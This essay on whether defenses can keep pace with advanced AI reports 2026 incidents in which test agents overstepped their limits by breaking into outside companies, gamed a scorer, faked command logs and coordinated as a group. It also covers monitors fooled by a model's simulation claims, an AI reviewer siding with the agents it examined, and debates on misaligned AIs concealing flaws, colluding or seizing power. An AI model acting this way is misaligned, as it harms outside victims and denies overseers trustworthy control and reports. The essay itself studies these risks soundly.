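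The test can reveal a missing idea only if the experts can think of it. That is plausible while the AI is roughly as good as they are. When it is far better, the experts would never think of most of the useful ideas, so their list will reveal few of the gaps. Training could also teach the system to hide only the ideas the experts are unlikely to find. And a system can list a project and then carry it out badly, as with the power grid's last flaw.

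In reply, Kokotajlo used OpenAI as his example again. If outside experts listed the best ways to prevent a concentration of power, quite possibly OpenAI would be pursuing none of the top ten. He wrote that nobody is making much of a fuss about this, and that a fuss would not work. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AI systems, disagreed. He argued that pressure from a few nonprofits might achieve little, but pressure from the US government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect. He thought OpenBrain's power over its own AIs was more like the latter.

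Kokotajlo conceded the point for a company that was united in wanting defenses and did not trust its AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and worried about competitors, terrorists and China, with perhaps a few suspicious junior employees. When the exchange on sabotage ended, nobody disputed that a suspicious and determined developer could make sabotage risky for an AI, but they still disagreed about whether the leader of a race would be that suspicious and determined. Davidson thought the employees would be, because they do not want to die. Kokotajlo thought they would be unable to tell an AI behaving reasonably from one plotting against them, so those who raised the alarm would fail to persuade the rest.

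That makes the ability to recognize a misaligned system very valuable. Eli Lifland, another *AI 2027* author, suggested that being able to evaluate alignment in 2028 might matter more than being able to produce it. Misaligned AIs would have to keep people from discovering a reliable test, possibly for years, and Lifland thought this could seriously constrain systems that were only somewhat better than humans.

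### Rivals with the same faults

Kokotajlo pointed out that France could survive the first attack, with a power grid and networks that resist superintelligent hacking, and still lose to the robot armies that Consensus-1 had built in the United States and China. Finnveden suggested dividing control inside the military, so that AIs from different companies run different units. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but expected it not to, because dividing control would slow the country down in its competition with China. By then, leaders would also have had years of apparent evidence that OpenBrain's systems were safe, along with skilled persuasion from the systems themselves.

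Dividing control helps only if the AIs do not all have the same faults. Suppose there are five leading systems, each with an even chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 3 percent (one in 32). If the companies use the same flawed method, so that the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, it is 50 percent. Demski expected something closer to the second case. Even hundreds of AI companies would use similar methods and data, he wrote, and AIs have already come to act like another AI because text it produced was in their training data. Kokotajlo added that making an AI safe takes time, so a company that did it properly would fall behind. He and Davidson disagreed about whether defenders six months behind could still cope.

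Misaligned systems might also turn on each other. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would not make a deal with people instead. One defector could expose all the others, and humans can make offers openly and back them with courts and contracts. AIs planning a coup have no such institutions, and they have reason to doubt each other's promises because the plan requires them to lie and break the law. Davidson compared the AIs to revolutionaries who turn on one another after winning.

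Whether an AI informs on a plot depends partly on how much it values additional resources, as an example with invented numbers shows. Three AIs plan a takeover that they expect to succeed with probability 0.6, and they would split the world's resources equally. People offer 1 percent of all resources to any AI that informs on the others, and each AI thinks there is a 0.9 chance that people will keep their word. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount gets 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 from the plot and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 from informing, so it joins the plot. An AI that finds 1 percent about as good as a third compares 0.6 with 0.9, so it informs. Davidson's hope is therefore strongest for AIs with modest wants. Finnveden worried about AIs that want as much as possible, because he doubted that people would credibly offer a large share of the future.

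Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought any such deal would be worthless because people could not enforce it against a superintelligence or trust any tool it gave them to check its promises. Davidson eventually accepted that superintelligent AIs would learn to make useful deals while humans might well not, but noted that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden replied that a few individuals would struggle to give an AI secure legal rights or any other lasting leverage unless a government took part. He also thought that once AIs became capable enough, people could no longer judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Davidson could imagine simpler evidence, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of the company.

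### Break-ins during testing

When these exchanges took place, AI systems attacking outsiders from within a developer's computers were mostly speculation. In 2026, four leading developers disclosed that their models had carried out such attacks during tests.

The largest incident began with an exercise called ExploitGym, in which a model tries to break into a practice program and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents (copies of its models that can use software tools) and meant to keep each one isolated. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task started a message board in an internal store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging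 Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between July 11 and 13. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

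The agents' position inside the company helped them. OpenAI had given them working credentials for the package store so that they could install software. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes there since May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, so they shut it down and repaired it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and a new board appeared the next day. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until July 20. The day before, agents running on a different internal model had used keys the earlier agents left behind to regain administrator access to the package store, which led to control of part of OpenAI's own research computing.

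Anthropic reported smaller cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), which describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, models had entered the systems of three organizations. Staff later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

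In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and collected several hundred rows of data.

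Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, in which an agent found its own way onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw. The programmer Simon Willison, who has collected such cases on his blog, records that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test by the outside firm Irregular (Willison 2026). Irregular also ran the Meta and Anthropic tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another test, by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

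The developers had asked the models to hack practice targets, not these organizations, and had switched off some of the safeguards that come with their public products to measure what the models could do. The cases show that harm to outsiders can begin in a developer's own tests, before anyone has released the model or decided to use it against anybody. They are much weaker evidence about hardened territories, because most of the defenses the models met were ordinary. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic openings, and the two victims the company could initially reach had not noticed. OpenAI's agents discovered new flaws, but in ordinary commercial software, not in the thoroughly checked code that Buterin wants for critical systems.

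### What the agents were after

None of the break-ins was an attempt to take over anything beyond the computers involved, and the investigators found narrow motives. At OpenAI, many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. They worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the exercise, but they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any string obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them then tried to fool the scorer, and they thought Hugging Face was a promising place to learn how it worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so submitting the strings would have succeeded.

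Wijk and colleagues examined the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents or strengthening the group. An AI model sorted these reasons, of which an agent could have several, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. Many agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for that reason, but this rarely stopped them. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of commands, nearly all of them small trials of a technique for deceiving the scorer. The agents seldom seemed interested in deceiving people.

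This incident bears on whether AIs would cooperate. Within days, separate copies that were supposed to be isolated found each other, divided up the work and made sacrifices for the group. They were nearly all copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and they shared a goal. The incident provides little evidence on whether rival companies' systems with conflicting aims would do the same.

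In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, since the models had said they were in a simulation. But in a fuller assessment in September, it faulted the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When researchers strengthened the signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

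The same assessment contains a small example of the pressure Kokotajlo described. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version trained without those exercises because employees found it much more usable and the two scored similarly on safety tests. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

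### Checking one AI with another

Davidson argued that people would notice sabotage. In 2026 people did find out what had happened, but they relied on AI for much of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reviewing model did not plainly call this deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the method would fail completely if the models were plotting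 together. Others complained that OpenAI had set the scope of the inquiry and could remove material from the published report.

A monitoring program at Anthropic had a similar weakness. When the company tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning included a claim that it was in a simulation, and the monitor therefore treated the actions as harmless. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A different set of monitors, which block actions as they occur, caught the behavior reliably. The weakness therefore has at least a partial remedy, which supports Davidson's view that developers who look for a fault can often find it and train or build around it.

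Kokotajlo does not expect this to be enough. Asked in a late July interview why developers could not keep learning from failures like the one at Hugging Face, he said that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). An AI that knows it is misaligned and understands its situation may conceal its misalignment until it no longer has to. The agents of 2026 left server logs, stolen files and thousands of messages for investigators to follow, but an AI that conceals a flaw it has found in a power grid may leave no such evidence until it exploits the flaw.

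## How large a lead could defeat existing defenses

Defenses can also fail without sabotage if a new AI system is much stronger than anything their builders prepared for. A new system overturns the balance when defenses that held against earlier systems fail against it before anyone can upgrade them. A system stronger than the defenders won't necessarily do this, because the old defenses may have enough margin to hold, or the defenders may repair the weakness in time.

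### Lead, pace and delay

A simple model has three quantities, all measured in months. L is the developer's lead, the time until the defenders have an AI as capable as the developer's is now. D is the time AI capability takes to double. R is the time the defenders need to design and install a countermeasure.

The evaluator METR reports that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), which is one available figure for the doubling time D. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A lead of L makes the developer's system 2^(L/D) times as capable as the defenders' own. At METR's pace, that ratio is about 1.8 for a lead of three months, 3.2 for six months and 10 for a year.

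Existing defenses are further behind than this. R months ago, the defenders designed the equipment that enters service today, using an AI that was then L months behind. The developer's newest system is therefore 2^((L + R)/D) times as capable as the systems the equipment was meant to stop.

| Lead (L) | Lead alone | Response takes 1 month | Response takes 6 months | Response takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
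| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 180 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 3.8 | 10 | 320 |
| 12 months | 10 | 12 | 32 | 1,000 |

If the defenses can withstand an attacker ten times as capable as the one their designers planned for, they hold as long as the developer's lead plus the response time (L + R) stays below about 12 months. A six-month lead then leaves six months to respond. That might be enough time to patch a program, but hardly enough to refit every hospital in a country. In this model, shortening installation by a month helps exactly as much as shortening the developer's lead by a month.

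A lead of a given number of months gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. METR's earlier work found a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. With a doubling time of seven months, a six-month lead gives a ratio of 1.8. A developer can now reach the same ratio with a three-month lead. If the developer sold the defenders its newest system, it would have no lead, but the defenders would then depend on an AI that might withhold the most important defenses.

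### Why task length is not military power

An AI with three times the time horizon of another is not three times as powerful in a war. METR (2026) explained many of the measure's limits. Time horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI must operate a computer by sight than for software tasks, and one leading model of 2025 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A developer could therefore be far ahead in finding software flaws but have almost no advantage in running a drone factory.

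An attacker who can easily retry does not need a 50 percent success rate on each attempt, since ten independent attempts that each work 20 percent of the time give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. But an attack that must disable every opposing weapon at once needs near certainty, and METR says that estimating time horizons at 99 percent reliability would take far larger and better sets of tasks. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while a military campaign requires many people and machines to work together against an enemy who adapts.

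Even within software, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

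The doubling time seems fairly robust. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If D is 10 percent higher or lower than 3.6 months, a six-month lead gives a ratio between 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time.

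The writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious challenge, because he doubts that the trend describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. Anthropic had released no comparable data, and Naam acknowledges the objection that it may be far ahead of the other two.

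If capability in messy work doubles more slowly than METR's trend, every ratio in the table is too high. The formula works with any measure of capability, as long as the defenses' margin is in the same units. Nobody has measured how much extra task length a power grid or a hospital could withstand, so the model can be used to compare leads and delays, but not to find the lead at which a real defense would fail.

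### The dispute over six months

In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about a six-month lead. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind would lose even with a well-behaved AI, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or undermine their preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

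Davidson answered that being six months late seemed fine, because a takeover needs physical infrastructure, which takes years to roll out. He concluded that a world where only one company solves alignment is less dangerous than many people think, and that this is a reason not to merge all the leading projects.

Davidson's reply adds to the model above the time A that the attacker needs to turn a new system into an attack. The attack comes A months after the leader's system exists, and the countermeasure is ready after L + R months, so the defenders are in time only if A is at least L + R. If a robot army takes 36 months to build and the defenses against it take 24, a six-month lead leaves the defenders six months to spare. If the defenses also take 36 months, the attack arrives six months before they are ready. Slow construction helps the defenders only if it delays the attacker by at least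 L months more than it delays the defenders.

Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that every workable attack needs a long, visible buildup, and that defenders can respond faster than the attacker can build. Defenders could improve their chances of responding in time by installing general protections before they know what the attack will be. Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on the assumption that the stronger AI can find at least one attack that is quick, or that defenders don't recognize until it begins. A software attack might take weeks to prepare and need no factories. If defenders start work only after they see the attack, even a very fast response is too late.

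Kokotajlo considers a three-month lead tolerable and a six-month lead dangerous. His fear of a six-month lead is much easier to justify in an intelligence explosion than at the present pace of progress. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the two leads correspond to ratios of 1.8 and 3.2, a difference that is hard to treat as the line between safety and defeat. If AI research by AI systems brought the doubling time down to one month, the ratios would be 8 and 64.

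There is some evidence on whether such an acceleration is coming. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

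Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating without more computing power, better AI must supply much more research labor, that labor must produce more research, and the research must lead to still better AI. Davidson now thinks the first of these effects is much stronger than he had believed. AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research without being held back by a shortage of computing power, which is evidence against the views of the most skeptical economists. A shortage could still hold research back later, and some advances may depend on ever larger training runs. He considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

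### When both sides invest more

Attackers and defenders will both get better AI over time, even if one side gets it sooner. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how the balance changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. They model conflict with a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's chance of success based on each side's investment. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

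In a ground war, small armies cannot cover a long border, so a somewhat larger invading force can get through the gaps. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can hold the whole line. The same researchers describe a similar pattern for software in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and foreign policy. At first, better tools mostly help the attacker find flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds every flaw, and the attacker has nothing left to exploit.

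Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability q. If the defender patches every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it, the attacker can expect to have 100 × q × (1 − q) usable flaws. That number rises from 9 when q is 0.1 to a peak of 25 when q is 0.5, then falls to 9 when q is 0.9 and about 1 when q is 0.99. Since one flaw may be enough for a break-in, the defender must find almost every flaw before the program is safe.

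A lead that would be disastrous in the middle of this transition might hardly matter at the end, when both sides find almost every flaw. If the defender finds each of 100 flaws with probability q, an attacker that searches 3.2 times as hard misses each one with probability (1 − q)^3.2. When the defender finds half of the flaws, the attacker has about 45 usable ones, compared with 25 if it searched only as hard as the defender. When the defender finds 99 percent, the attacker has about one in either case.

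This reassuring result holds only if both sides can find the same flaws given enough time. If only the stronger AI can recognize five of the hundred flaws, the defender will never find those five, however long it searches. Garfinkel and Dafoe's two models also do not determine how long the dangerous middle period lasts, or whether, for every kind of attack, the defender can eventually cover everything.

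### Copying the attacker's strategy

Defenders might not need to predict an attacker's strategy if they can copy it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, examines the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of influence. They could later use that influence for whatever they want. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win some symmetric games. An extra move never hurts in these games, so the first player could copy any such strategy.

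If the assumption holds, misaligned systems that control 10 percent of the world's resources should end up with about 10 percent of the influence. They could not turn a small share into control of everything, because the owners of the other 90 percent could do anything they did to grow. Christiano adopts the assumption for the sake of argument and does not claim that it will be true in practice.

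Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that people may be unable to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they can't understand it. An AI that defers to its users' present wishes will also defer to their mistakes, while an unaligned AI can optimize freely and exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that people would not have to understand the strategy themselves. They would want their AI to gather useful resources and keep them in charge, and it could use everything the unaligned systems knew about which resources were useful. His reply requires the defenders to have an AI about as good at strategy as the attacker's, which they would not have if the attacker had a large lead.

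To keep their share of resources, the defenders also have to care about the distant future as much as an unaligned AI does. If the AI cares more about it than most people do, it will save and invest more, and its share will grow. Christiano agreed that this was a worry, and added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

Weaker defenders also have a problem with time. If an attacker builds factories, a defender who notices can build them too, though it will be somewhat behind. But a defender cannot copy a successful first strike after suffering one, or claim land or minerals that someone else already holds. Copying works best for strategies that pay off gradually, that defenders can observe and that remain open to latecomers. Wei Dai concluded that if making the assumption true is too hard, it would make more sense to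 try to stop unaligned AI from arising, either by gaining a large enough advantage or by coordinating the world's governments.

### Winning without an attack

Defenses also don't stop one country from outgrowing the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative post, examines this possibility. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts at eight times the size of the other stays at eight times the size. With AI that can do both mental and physical work, a country could turn output into more labor, which produces more output, so its growth rate might rise as its economy grows.

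Forethought, a research organization, illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed of growth. With k at 0.01 per year, a country that starts with an output of 2 reaches 10 after 40 years, while a country that starts with 1 reaches only 1.7. The ratio between them grows from 2 to 6 in that time, and nine years later it is about 51. No real economy could follow this curve for long, because the leading country's output would become infinite in year 50, but the gap can become enormous well before physical limits stop the growth.

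Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States produces a quarter of the world's output and the other countries trade with each other, their combined economy is three times as large and outgrows the American one. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought finds it plausible that the leader in AI would reach that share, and notes that the United States and its allies together already exceed it. Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. But if growth became fast enough, a country might make up the loss within weeks.

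Forethought finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Other countries can copy what the leader has to invent. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are. An American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It considers such an effort most likely from a bloc that wants to outgrow its ideological rivals, and also possible after a small group has seized power.

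A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected much less copying, because once AIs do the research, no human employees know the secrets and a foreign government cannot place a human spy among the researchers. The commenter thought even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

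Hardening helps to meet the condition about attack. Countries that saw a rival pulling ahead might threaten to bomb its data centers or sabotage its power supply, and strong defenses would make those threats less credible. Defending territories against conquest could therefore make it easier for one of them to outgrow the rest.

A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first captured much of the rest would have resources that no later inventor on Earth could match. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly all of the solar system's resources, or only about 60 percent.

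Forethought also considers a single company that buys $1 trillion worth of self-replicating machinery. If the machinery doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. But Forethought estimates that such machinery would at first double about once a year, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. Forethought originally thought monthly doubling unlikely, but later added a note to its post calling it more plausible if AI software has first improved itself very rapidly.

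### How quickly followers catch up

All of these arguments depend on how long a leader can stay ahead, and recent leads have been short. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model that anyone could download. Forethought writes that DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques. It adds that OpenAI's announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. The announcement included a graph of how o1 improved when it had more computing power to think. At METR's current pace, a four-month gap corresponds to a ratio of about 2.2.

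The leading companies have also been close to each other in capability. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* observed in 2025 that three companies had released models within three months of each other that were all starting to make progress on the same difficult reasoning test. In the internal figures Naam collected, OpenAI's time horizon is only about a third longer than Google's, if the two companies measure it comparably.

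Followers can catch up by reading published results, hiring people who know the methods or stealing the files. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When a company sells access to its AI over the internet, a competitor can collect examples of how the AI solves problems and train on them. Open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download, then spread the resulting capabilities further, because defenders in every country can run them without the developer's permission. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the strongest closed ones.

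These gaps are between publicly available models. If a developer keeps a system to itself for three months before selling access, a competitor four months behind the public version is seven months behind the real frontier, and at METR's pace the ratio is 3.8 instead of 2.2. Competitors also cannot distill a model until its developer gives outsiders access. A developer or government that wanted to keep its lead could withhold its best system, publish nothing about it and give up the revenue. The short leads of recent years arose while companies were selling their best models to the public, so they are weak evidence of how long a lead would last if its owner decided to protect it.

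## Software, biology and nuclear forces as test cases

Software patches, air filters and missile submarines fail in different ways when an attacker gets a better AI, and the people who depend on them need very different amounts of time to recover.

### Removing flaws before release

Buterin expects defense to win in the end in software because developers can run AI tools that look for vulnerabilities (flaws that let an outsider misuse a program) before release. He also counts on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement. A correct proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, but it covers only the stated requirement and assumes that the hardware works as designed. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to make critical chips that others can check.

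He also argues that if a hundred million superintelligent programmers could not write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the pessimists imagine. This is a good reason to think that secure software is possible, but a weaker reason to expect it on any particular hospital computer, because the owner may never ask an AI to repair an old program, and a misaligned AI may leave a flaw in on purpose.

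The Firefox browser is an encouraging case. Its developer, Mozilla, tested the code with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organizations. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, one Firefox release then fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* adds that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

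Mozilla argues that this should favor defenders. Automatic tools used to miss many flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code, so an attacker could spend months looking for just one. Once machines find every flaw that people can, that search turns up only flaws the developer already knows about. Mozilla had seen no flaw that the best human researchers could not have found, and it concluded that the defects are finite and defenders can find them all. A footnote adds that this depends on people still being able to understand the code. If AI writes ever larger programs that nobody can follow, new flaws may appear as fast as the tools find old ones.

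The data-transfer program curl may show what the end of this process looks like. After its maintainers had checked it with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl probably still had flaws, though. By November, Anthropic had published 34 reports of vulnerabilities in it, and the maintainers had rejected 19, so as many as 15 may be real.

### A jump in attack ability

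Mythos Preview also improved the attacker's tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. A security team that had planned its repairs around that trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than it expected.

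It is less clear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview did raise fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers time.

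An attack on a defended network takes more than a working exploit. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, the simulated networks were vulnerable, and according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the British institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. The 2026 break-ins did not settle this either, since most of the victims had ordinary defenses.

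The number of known vulnerabilities has grown very quickly. By November 13, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries in the public catalog for 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares this with 48,150 for all of 2025, though that figure comes from a different counter. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post from the security group Cisco Talos, reports that Microsoft's monthly count rose from about 100 before June to 1,415 in October. Some of the growth comes from old records. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* noted in June that two large catalogers had been adding them, and that the number of flaws needing urgent repair had stayed flat.

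Later figures suggest that attackers are benefiting too, but less than the rise in recorded flaws implies. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that recorded flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws used in real attacks rose 37 percent. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, which makes the yearly rate about two-thirds higher. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, which means that the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total does.

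Hinton adds that Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If so, 2026 may be the dangerous middle period in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when both sides search harder and many flaws remain. The peak may still be ahead, because each stronger model can search the same code again. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as even better at finding flaws.

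### Repairs that come too late

The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that the technology favors defenders, provided that they can write patches and get them to users quickly (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Many defenders cannot do this. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected partners access to its strongest models to search important software for flaws, and reports some of those it finds to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source programs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed by early November. Since September, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

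That comparison exaggerates the backlog. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that most of the findings were unreviewed candidates. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws, so the 217 fixes were about 4 percent of what they could have repaired. By the end of November, confirmed fixes had reached 629, or 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A rise of 412 in four weeks, after a rise of 15 in the previous two months, suggests that fixes were being recorded late. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the list omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Even so, thousands of flaws that developers knew about had no confirmed repair.

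Researchers usually tell a developer about a flaw privately and publish the details after a fixed period. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announces that it is cutting this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. One reason to hurry is that somebody else's AI may find the same flaw while it is still secret. But if the developer hasn't fixed the flaw by the deadline, publishing the details helps attackers before it helps defenders.

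Releasing a patch can also help attackers, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see what the developer fixed. Google's researchers think attackers increasingly use AI to do this. If attackers need 20 days to turn a published patch into an exploit, a company that installs patches after 14 days is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the same company is exposed for 12 days with every serious patch.

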